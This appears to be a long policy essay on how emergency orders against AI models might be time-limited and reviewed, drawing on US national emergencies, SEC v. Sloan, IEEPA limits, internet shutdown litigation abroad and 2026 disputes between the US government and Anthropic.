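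The oldest US national emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the embassy hostages in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency for another year on 3 November. Its stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. The second reason refers to something specific, because those agreements created a tribunal that has kept working for decades. But neither reason describes an emergency in the ordinary sense.

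The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, including some that don't involve IEEPA. The first 32, declared between 1979 and August 2001, are old enough to show how emergencies end. Presidents revoked 22 of them, sometimes while declaring a replacement, and eight were still in force in June 2026. No president ended or renewed one from 1980, which seems to have been forgotten. Only one clearly expired under the annual renewal rule. It protected Russian government property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and President Obama had declared a new emergency covering the same property the year before it expired.

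Missing a renewal deadline may not end an emergency. An emergency about Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, but the Brennan Center lists it as still in effect.

Another emergency on the list is directly relevant to the June order. In August 2001, Congress let the statute behind American export controls expire. President Bush declared an emergency and used IEEPA to keep the export rules in force. They ran mainly on that basis until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and President Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025. Similarly, if a new AI law made an order shutting down an AI model expire after ten days, the Commerce Department might reissue it on day eleven as an "is informed" letter, unless Congress had forbidden that.

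### Why presidents keep renewing

To renew an emergency, a president only has to issue a short notice that few people read. Ending one can unfreeze an enemy's money or look like a concession, and the president will take the blame if something then goes wrong. The president has usually either declared the emergency or inherited it along with the officials who run it. Unsurprisingly, some experts quoted by Casey and colleagues regard the process as pro forma.

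A change of president has often done more to end an emergency than its expiry date. In February 2024, President Biden declared an emergency over violence in the West Bank, and he renewed it on 14 January 2025. President Trump revoked it six days later, on his first day in office.

Long emergencies aren't necessarily abuses. Some threats last for decades, and Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use IEEPA to impose sanctions. The annual notice also puts a reason on the public record, which Anthropic's customers didn't get in June. A shutdown of a popular American model would probably face more pressure at renewal than a freeze on foreign officials' bank accounts, because the people it hurts can vote and hire lobbyists. Still, an expiry date is mainly a reminder that the order is due for renewal if one official can extend it alone, on the same facts.

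### Thirty-seven orders in a row

A much stricter rule applied to stock trading. A statute let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing, "for a period not exceeding ten days", if it thought the public interest and the protection of investors required it. In November 1973 the SEC used this power against Canadian Javelin, apparently because the company had issued misleading press releases. It then issued one ten-day order after another until January 1975. Three months later it started again, citing a Canadian police investigation into manipulation of the shares, and issued 37 consecutive orders that stopped trading for just over a year.

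In court, the SEC offered a hearing to Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares of Canadian Javelin. He asked for the hearing and sued when it didn't take place. The last order had long expired by the time he argued his own case before the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices decided *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) anyway, because the orders were too short for a court to review while they lasted and the company was likely to face more of them. All nine agreed that the SEC had exceeded its authority.

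Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, read ten days as the maximum for any single set of circumstances, however often the SEC reconsidered the matter. Other parts of the statute required notice and a hearing before a longer suspension, so the ten-day power was a stopgap that gave the SEC time to prepare an injunction or another lasting remedy. The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence. Rehnquist replied that agencies often say this about any procedure in which the other side can answer, and that Congress had decided ten days was enough. The SEC had sued for an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of orders.

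The SEC also argued that it had renewed suspensions since 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. The majority held that neither could override a clear limit in the statute.

*Sloan* leaves room for a second order if the SEC discovers a second, unrelated scheme. The SEC's lawyer offered three grounds for the second series, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that this would still leave 34 orders without one. For orders against AI systems, the exception for new schemes could become a large loophole, because people find new jailbreaks all the time and an official could cite a new one every ten days.

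Justice Brennan's separate opinion suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the SEC explain each suspension. He feared the ruling would "have no force" otherwise. He pointed out that the SEC had suspended one stock for 13 years, and that its public notices normally repeated the words of the statute instead of giving reasons. If the first order gives no reasons, a judge can't easily tell whether the reasons for the second are new.

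*Sloan* wouldn't help against an emergency declared under IEEPA, because the National Emergencies Act expressly allows renewal. It wouldn't have helped Anthropic either, because ECRA sets no time limit on an "is informed" letter. A law that limited an order to ten days but called it "renewable" would probably also lose most of the benefit of *Sloan*.

### Making somebody else agree

Some members of Congress want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to keep them. An early version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, described in Aftergood's *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (2019), would have reversed the existing default in this way, but it didn't become law. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced a new version in August 2026 (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

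Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it, and Congress would have to approve it again every year. Members could approve an emergency while rejecting some of the powers the president wanted to use. The bill would limit debate and move the approval measure out of committee after ten days, to prevent anyone from blocking it through delay. If Congress didn't approve, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that presidential term. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* supported the 2023 version, arguing that it kept presidents flexible immediately after a crisis.

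But the bill exempts emergencies in which the president uses only IEEPA, so most of the emergencies now in force would keep today's rules. The sponsors may have wanted to spare Congress dozens of sanctions votes every year. The bill also wouldn't apply to an order like Lutnick's, because ECRA doesn't require a declared emergency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 125* (2025) would also set a 30-day limit. Another bill in Congress, H.R. 3908, would instead count 20 days on which each house is in session, which could take two months or more if there is a long summer recess.

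The European Union's sanctions normally expire after six or twelve months unless all the member governments agree to renew them, so a single government can block a renewal. In March 2025 Hungary held one up until the others agreed to remove several people from the sanctions list. Some sanctions therefore ended because of the expiry date, but through political bargaining rather than a review of the evidence.

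The EU's ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT is closer to an order against an AI service. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU prohibited European companies from carrying several RT channels until 31 July. The French channel sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban less than five months after it began, in *RT France v Council* (2022). The judges accepted that the urgency allowed the Council to act without hearing the channel first. They also found the ban proportionate partly because it was temporary and reversible and the Council would have to reconsider it.

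The Council had just renewed the ban for six months when the judges ruled, and it was still renewing it in 2025. RT France had closed in early 2023, after the French authorities froze its bank accounts under later sanctions. A court that reviews an order less strictly because it is temporary should therefore review each renewal more strictly, as the EU's highest court did in Yassin Kadi's case.

None of these rules applied to the June letter, but one way to compare them is to work out when each would have forced Lutnick to seek an extension.

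| Rule | First period | Who can extend | Date for a letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | 1 year | The president alone | 12 June 2027 |
| EU sanctions, at six months | 6 months | All member governments together | 12 December 2026 |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | Congress, by passing a law | 12 July 2026 |
| Trading suspensions after *Sloan* | 10 days | Nobody, on the same facts | 22 June 2026 |

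Lutnick withdrew his order on 30 June, so only the ten-day limit would have affected it. Congress is better suited to deciding how long a general emergency power should exist than whether one company has fixed one flaw. A judge or expert panel is better suited to deciding whether a particular order should continue. India also sets a short limit, capping internet shutdown orders at 15 days, but there too officials can issue a new order when the old one ends.

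### How far IEEPA reaches

If the courts rejected the export theory behind the June order, officials might turn to IEEPA. Three limits on the statute would then matter.

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to tax imports from most of the world. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains that IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation but never mentions tariffs or duties, which Congress names when it wants to delegate the power to impose them. The majority also thought that such a large, open-ended power called for a narrow reading of the law. According to the Supreme Court, the appeals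 court had also objected that the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration".

The lawsuit ended the tariffs after about a year. The annual renewal date would not have ended them, because Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency in March, a month after losing the case. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits or drug smuggling were "unusual and extraordinary" threats, so presidents still have wide discretion to declare an emergency.

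Within hours of the ruling, Trump imposed a different tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Troutman Pepper Locke expected officials to use that time to build the evidence for more durable tariffs. *Sloan* says a short emergency power should work this way, with the temporary measure giving officials time to prepare a better-supported one.

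*Learning Resources* would help an AI developer less than it seems to, because IEEPA plainly allows a president to block dealings with foreigners, which is what the government wanted in June. The developer's better argument would be that the statute covers only transactions or property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The statute wouldn't support cutting off an American customer of an American model.

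The exemption for informational materials is more promising for developers. Congress added it in 1988 and later extended it to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". It bars presidents from using IEEPA to restrict such material directly or indirectly, with some exceptions for national security controls and espionage. In 2020 judges relied on it to block Trump's first TikTok restrictions, because banning the app would have indirectly stopped people from exchanging videos.

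A model's answers are mostly text, pictures and computer code, so they look like information. The government would reply that the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, as the Harvard Law Review mentions, and that a model generates its answer after the customer asks. A developer could respond that Congress put no such condition in the statute. The Treasury's reading might also give published model weights more protection than a hosted service, because a file that anyone can download already exists. That would be awkward for a government worried mainly about open-weight models.

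Harvard Law Review also considers a 2019 emergency over technology from foreign adversaries and finds it a poor fit for an order against Anthropic, because it was aimed at imports. It would fit an order against a Chinese chatbot much better.

The third limit concerns software that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Part of the service consisted of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The developers had permanently given up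 the ability to alter these contracts, so nobody could control them or keep anyone else from using them.

A hosted model is the opposite case because its developer controls it. The law firm BCLP notes that the ruling probably doesn't apply where somebody keeps some control. An open-weight model falls in between. Each copy sits on a computer whose owner can delete it or lock other people out, and the developer may still hold rights in the original. A court could therefore treat each copy as property even if nobody controls all of them. That might not help the government much, since it would still have to find the copies.

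### Waiting for an order to run out

A developer under a ten-day order could fix nothing and wait for the order to expire, which may worry officials. Waiting would cost about $286 million at the rate in the earlier invented example, where a two-week shutdown cost $400 million. Most developers would rather spend that time on a repair, which would also reassure customers. But even a cooperative developer might not solve the problem before the order expires. Anthropic's models were off for more than two weeks while the company improved its classifier and negotiated.

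What happens after an emergency order expires depends on which other powers officials have. The SEC could replace a ten-day suspension with an injunction or, after a hearing, with a suspension of up to twelve months. American officials have no comparable power over AI models. The Commerce Department could write a public export rule, but that would cover only exports. If Congress created a short shutdown power and nothing to follow it, a stubborn developer could wait for the order to expire.

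A rule that allowed renewal only on new evidence would make this worse. If a developer ignored a dangerous flaw for ten days, it would get its model back because there would be no new evidence to justify renewal. Justice Blackmun had a similar worry in *Sloan*. He agreed that a year of unexplained suspensions was unlawful, but thought Congress had left the SEC some power to renew in a continuing emergency, for example while it arranged a hearing.

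The better rule is that officials can't extend the order alone, even with new evidence, but a judge or independent panel can extend it on the old evidence if the danger remains. The developer would have little to gain from waiting for the order to expire, because the reviewer would ask what it had done in the meantime. Officials would have to file before the order ran out, and Congress would need to decide what happens if the reviewer is late. Letting the order lapse could allow the release of a dangerous model just because the court was busy, while letting it continue would keep the developer under the order because of the delay. A single fixed extension of a few days seems a reasonable compromise if officials filed on time.

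## What internet shutdowns show about abuse

Limits on emergency orders only help if officials obey them. Orders against AI systems are too new to show whether officials would, but internet shutdowns have a much longer record. For well over a decade, governments have ordered telecom companies to cut connections or block services, usually at short notice and citing public safety. Courts in several countries have tried to make governments publish these orders, limit how long they last and defend them before a judge.

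### Counting shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Rosson and Anthonio wrote it for Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a worldwide coalition against shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and another 64 came during protests or political unrest. Eleven were meant to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

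Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they did, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Protests can turn violent, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. Some cases look worse. In March 2025, Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography, when the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case.

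The total covers more than government orders to cut off the internet. It includes blocks on single apps, as well as cyberattacks and air strikes on telecom equipment. Eight groups other than the military government caused 19 of Myanmar's 95 shutdowns. One entry can cover many cuts, and Iraq's six entries cover 36 nationwide cuts during exams. The coalition relies on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, so it misses some shutdowns, and better monitoring could raise the total even if governments behaved the same. The coalition regards every shutdown as unacceptable and doesn't try to separate out the justified ones, so the total isn't a count of abuses.

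The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* uses a different method and records far fewer shutdowns than Access Now's coalition. It counts 916 over seven years, while the coalition found 906 in the last three of those years alone. About 71% of the Internet Society's cases lasted a day or less, and 95% ended within 30 days.

These counts can't show how often officials abuse the power. It is more useful to look at what officials did after courts set rules.

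### Kashmir and the Indian Supreme Court

On 4 August 2019 the Indian authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet throughout the Kashmir valley. The next day the government ended the region's special constitutional status, and local magistrates restricted movement and public gatherings. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, said she could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition for about two months. She asked India's Supreme Court to restore communications, and Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, brought a similar case.

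The government had a serious argument, because Kashmir had suffered from terrorism for decades and officials feared that people outside the country would use social media to stir up violence. They said they had tried blocking only certain websites in 2017 and had failed. The government's lawyer also argued that officers on the ground knew better than judges how much restriction was necessary. Supporters of fast AI orders make a similar argument.

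In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the people challenging the orders had not seen them. The government first claimed the orders were privileged, then dropped that claim and produced only samples, saying there were too many orders and they changed every day. The Supreme Court of India did not accept this excuse.

India's 2017 suspension rules required officials to write down their reasons but not to publish anything. The Supreme Court later required them to publish every order, partly so that people could challenge it. If the government wants to keep part of an order from a court, it has to justify this in a sworn statement.

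The judges also required suspensions to be proportionate. Officials may suspend a whole service only if this is necessary and unavoidable, and they must first look for a less intrusive measure. The government should at least have examined whether it could block only social media.

The judges held that an indefinite suspension is unlawful. The 2017 rules set no maximum length, but they required a committee of senior officials to check each order within five working days. As a stopgap, the judges told the committee to repeat its check at least every seven working days and to ask each time whether the order was still proportionate.

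The ruling did not itself restore anyone's internet access. Because the judges thought there might still be a danger and did not know which orders were in force, they told officials to review their own orders and revoke any that broke the new rules. The government had not produced all the orders, and in effect it benefited from withholding them.

When the Supreme Court of India (2020) returned to the matter in May, officials were still limiting mobile internet to 2G speed, too slow for most video. The judges left the decision to another committee of officials. Full-speed mobile internet came back in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began.

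### What Indian officials did next

In November 2020 the Indian government capped each suspension order at 15 days. The *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* keep the cap and explicitly require the government to publish orders. Each order must state the reasons for the suspension and the area and type of service affected, and officials must first consider whether other reasonable means would work. If a less senior official issues the order because the home secretary can't, the home secretary must confirm it within 24 hours or it lapses. The review committee can now set an order aside.

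These rules are much stricter than anything that applied to Lutnick's letter, and far more open than the mostly secret US protocol for shutting down mobile networks. But they set no deadline for putting an order online. *Comments on the draft Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, 2024*, from SFLC.in, an Indian legal group that campaigns against shutdowns, had pointed out this gap in the draft. The rules also leave out the repeated checks that the Supreme Court had ordered, so a 15-day order needs only one check.

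Officials have often ignored the duty to publish. India had 428 recorded shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that most of the state governments responsible were still not publishing their orders. In December 2025, the state of Odisha cut off the internet in the Malkangiri district after an attack on a village there. SFLC.in's *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), which also reviews Indian cases, lists seven consecutive orders for that shutdown, each lasting between 12 and 36 hours. SFLC.in found none of them on the state's official website, though newspapers had reproduced some of the text.

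Later that month, the state of Assam shut down mobile internet in two districts under the 2017 rules, which no longer applied, and gave no end date. It again gave no end date in January 2026, when it cut off two more districts for four days. These lapses may have been careless, but they show how little attention some officials pay to the rules.

In Manipur, where ethnic violence broke out in May 2023, officials renewed a shutdown every five days and copied the same justification each time, according to SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*.

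In 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir improved their orders somewhat by naming the rule they were using and limiting some orders to particular phone masts or to a certain distance from a place. These limits probably left fewer people without a connection. But officials still gave stock reasons such as "anti-national elements", and people often saw the orders only after they had expired. Rosson and Anthonio note that India's total of 65 shutdowns in 2025 was its lowest since 2017. The rules may have helped, or there may have been less unrest.

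### Togo, Nigeria and New Caledonia

In three other cases, judges ruled against the government after the service had come back.

| Case | Order | Service restored | Main ruling | Time from order to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, internet | 5 and 19 September 2017 | 10 and 21 September 2017 | 25 June 2020 | About 34 months |
| Kashmir, all communications | 4 August 2019 | In stages, until February 2021 | 10 January 2020 | About 5 months |
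| Nigeria, Twitter | 4 June 2021 | January 2022 | 14 July 2022 | About 13 months |
| New Caledonia, TikTok | 14 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 1 April 2025 | About 10½ months |

According to dates from CIVICUS Monitor, Togo cut off the internet twice during mass protests for a limit on presidential terms. Seven organisations and a journalist sued in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The government said that hate speech was spreading online and that it feared a civil war. In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the court held that a government may interfere with internet access only under a law that specifies the grounds, and Togo had no such law.

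The judges told Togo to adopt a proper legal framework and not to shut down the internet again (Media Defence, *Landmark Judgment*). They also awarded the eight applicants a total of 16 million CFA francs (Newsdiaryonline, *Rights' violation*), or about $29,000. The applicants had estimated the cost to Togo's economy at $1.8 million, so the award was unlikely to deter further shutdowns.

It didn't deter Togo's authorities from blocking Facebook, YouTube, Signal and other services, some for up to three months, when protests over a new constitution broke out in June 2025. They also made the internet too slow to use from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September.

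Nigeria banned Twitter just after the company removed a tweet by President Buhari that some people read as a threat of genocide, according to EFF's *Nigerian Twitter Ban Declared Unlawful* (2022). The government's official reason was that people were using Twitter to undermine the country. The attorney general then ordered prosecutions of people who kept using it. A Nigerian rights group and 176 citizens asked the ECOWAS court to suspend both the ban and the prosecutions, according to JURIST's *ECOWAS court orders Nigeria to stop prosecuting Twitter users* (2021). CPJ's *West Africa court orders Nigeria to refrain from sanctioning media* (2021) reports that within weeks the judges told Nigeria not to punish users while the case went on, but left the ban in place.

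The government lifted the ban after seven months, once Twitter had agreed to conditions such as setting up a local company. Six months later the judges declared the ban unlawful and ordered Nigeria not to repeat it (Media Defence's *Judgment*). A deal between the government and the company, rather than the court's ruling, had therefore restored the service.

The French case is the most useful for AI because the judges accepted that the emergency was real. Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, and several people died over the next two days. The prime minister decided to block TikTok there. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2024) had to challenge a decision it knew about only from the prime minister and the press.

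On 23 May an urgent applications judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block. The court's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the challengers had not shown that the block caused them immediate, concrete harm. People could still use every other social network, newspapers and television, and the government had promised to lift the block when order returned.

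Ten months later the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the decision. It held that in exceptional circumstances the prime minister could block a social network even without a specific law, and that TikTok's algorithms had spread calls to violence very quickly. But officials may impose a complete block only if no milder technical measure, such as disabling some of the app's features, is immediately available, and only for as long as they need to find and introduce one. The prime minister had set no end date and had tied the block to the unrest, not to the search for an alternative.

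The block still had no end date on 23 May, when the urgent applications judge treated the government's promise to lift it as a reason to leave it in place.

### Which limits worked

Officials in India have mostly failed to publish shutdown orders as required, probably because an unpublished order works as well as a published one and no official is penalized for keeping it secret. But an order lapses if officials don't confirm it within 24 hours. Four of the eight Kashmir orders that the Supreme Court saw confirmed the other four. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that officials follow a rule more carefully when breaking it would make the order lapse.

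An AI law could use the same incentive by making an order binding on the developer only once the government has published its legal basis and scope. This would delay an order against a hosted model by a few minutes, and the developer's lawyers would check that the government had complied. But publishing the legal basis does little to prevent abuse if the law itself is too broad. The applicants in the Togo case complained that the government was already drafting a law that would let it block the internet whenever it liked.

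The 15-day cap seems to have led officials to split long shutdowns into successive orders more than to shorten them. Most shutdowns last a day, so the cap doesn't affect them, and officials can extend longer ones with a new order. Malkangiri's seven orders add up to less than seven days, well within the cap. Odisha extended its shutdown as a precaution even after reports that the situation was stabilising, though short orders might still do some good if they made officials reconsider.

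The French test is better at limiting how long a shutdown lasts. Applied to Fable 5, it would allow a complete shutdown only until Anthropic could introduce a narrower fix, such as its improved classifier. To keep the shutdown in place after that, officials would have to explain why the fix was not enough.

Final rulings did little for the people who had lost their connection. Kashmir was the only case in which judges ruled while the service was still restricted, and they left the restrictions in place. Narrower steps that courts took before their final rulings had more effect. The ECOWAS court tried to protect Nigerian users from prosecution during the ban, and officials in Manipur began reconnecting some less affected districts after the state's High Court intervened in June 2023.

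Review inside the government is harder to assess. SFLC.in calls India's review committees a rubber stamp because they consist entirely of officials. That may be right, but the committees don't publish their deliberations, so outsiders can't tell how often they have rejected an order.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many of the 313 shutdowns took place in wars or under governments that tolerate little opposition. The conduct of Myanmar's military rulers is weak evidence of how an American commerce secretary would use a shutdown power. India and France are better comparisons because both have elections and independent courts, but officials in both countries still issued open-ended orders and failed to publish them properly.

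The harm is usually very different too, because a shutdown can stop a whole population from speaking to one another, while an order against one model takes away a product. An aid worker in Myanmar told reporters that people run for shelter when their phone signal disappears, because an air strike often follows. When Fable 5 went offline in June, its users could still read the news, criticise the order on X and try another company's model. Judges would probably give this difference a lot of weight, as the urgent applications judge did when considering the alternatives to TikTok.

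An order to switch off an AI model may also be easier to justify than an internet shutdown because it can work better. In Assam, rumours could still spread by phone call and home broadband after officials cut off mobile internet. Switching off a hosted model removes the dangerous capability, unless another available model has it too.

Blocks on a single platform are a closer comparison, and the main worry with them is that officials want to punish the company. Nigeria banned Twitter after the company embarrassed the president, and lifted the ban after the company accepted conditions. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the US government before June, and got its models back partly by making promises. This doesn't prove that Lutnick had a bad motive, but in both cases the government negotiated with a company after cutting off its service and before a court had decided whether it was entitled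 to do so.

The comparison becomes stronger as more people depend on a few models. An Indian shutdown order often covers a single district, whereas Lutnick's letter affected customers worldwide, including businesses such as Legion that had built products on Anthropic's models. A hospital or law firm may not know which model its software uses until the software stops working. Switching to a competitor helps less if officials are also limiting access to competitors' models, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.6 in June.

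Some orders against AI systems would also be much easier to hide than a shutdown. Volunteers can detect a blocked website or a slowed connection with public measurement tools, which campaigners used to document Togo's restrictions in 2025. If a government secretly ordered a developer to make its chatbot refuse questions about a protest, users would see only the refusal and might assume it was the company's own policy.

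## Whether courts can act in time

Judges in the internet shutdown cases mostly ruled after service had returned. American judges have been faster, first ruling 27 to 57 days after the order in four disputes over orders against technology companies. That is quick for a lawsuit, but Lutnick's June order lasted only 18 days.

| Challenger and date of order | First ruling | Days from order (from lawsuit) | Main ground | Result | Aftermath |
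|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat users, 6 August 2020 | 19 September 2020 | 44 (29) | Free speech | Judge blocked the ban | President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 |
| TikTok, 6 August 2020 | 27 September 2020 | 52 (9) | IEEPA's protection for informational materials | Judge blocked the ban on downloads | Judges blocked the other restrictions that autumn, and Biden revoked the order in June 2021 |
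| Xiaomi, 14 January 2021 | 12 March 2021 | 57 (42) | Too little evidence and explanation | Judge suspended the designation | The Pentagon dropped the designation in May 2021 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco, 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 (17) | Retaliation for speech | Judge blocked the designation and a wider ban | Anthropic won the final judgment in August |
| Anthropic in Washington, 3 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 36 (30) | Retaliation, and misuse of a second statute | Court refused to suspend the exclusion | Anthropic lost in September and asked for a rehearing |

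### Three bans with a starting date

In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions involving WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, to begin in 45 days. The app's owner, Tencent, did not sue, but a group of American users did, arguing that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no other practical way to reach their relatives and community. The government argued that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and censor what they read. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that China was a serious threat, but saw very little evidence that a complete ban would address it, when officials could have kept the app off government devices instead. She blocked the ban the day before it was due to start.

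Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban on TikTok downloads on the evening it was due to begin. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled for Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, three days before Americans would have had to stop buying its shares. The Pentagon had named Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", citing its work on 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, but Contreras thought this was too little evidence. In a companion case, he suspended the designation of Luokung, a mapping company, because the Pentagon had given it no notice, explanation or chance to respond (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

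So the judges acted in time in 2020 and 2021 largely because the orders set a later date for taking effect, which let them rule before anyone lost the app or the right to buy the shares. An order against a dangerous model can't come with 45 days' notice, so we can learn little from these cases about how a court would have handled the June letter.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The 2026 designation is a closer comparison because it took effect at once. It grew out of a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked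 Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI can do.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken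 literally, this covered Amazon and Google, whose computers Anthropic runs on.

The formal documents followed on 3 March and relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41 refers instead to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. It normally requires officials to notify the supplier first, but they can delay this if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

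Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco 17 days later. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the record "strongly suggests" that the official reasons were a pretext. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked both social media directives and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. Lin delayed the order for seven days, so relief came 34 days after the posts. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

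The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed instead to hear the case quickly. Anthropic was therefore still shut out of Pentagon contracts, even though it had won an injunction.

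### Two courts and two answers

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that an official finished three days after the posts. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not contest this, but argued that the company might hide a flaw in a future version and that its hostile statements to the press had destroyed trust. The government also pointed out that Amodei had long criticised military uses of AI, but the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its terms.

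Lin answered in her August ruling that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. The official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had shown no urgency that could excuse the lack of a prior hearing, and had not seriously considered milder measures. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

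Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, who had also written the decision against the Xinjiang textile company, noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. He held that notice soon after the exclusion, with a fair chance to respond, satisfied due process. On speech, he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

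The two statutes are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Katsas read "manipulate" as requiring no bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Henderson, who wrote *Ralls*, dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts of subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract.

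But the judges also read the facts differently. Lin gave a much milder account of what seem to be the same incidents. In one, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the refusals. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked about an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The government's case is strongest when it acts as a customer. An army has good reason to avoid equipment that might not follow an instruction, and even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who expected the designation to fail, accept that a supplier with a veto over military uses could be a vulnerability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty justifies buying from another supplier, but it does much less to justify cutting a company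 off from its own suppliers. A regulator who switches off a model for everyone isn't acting as a customer, so it can't rely on a customer's freedom to choose.

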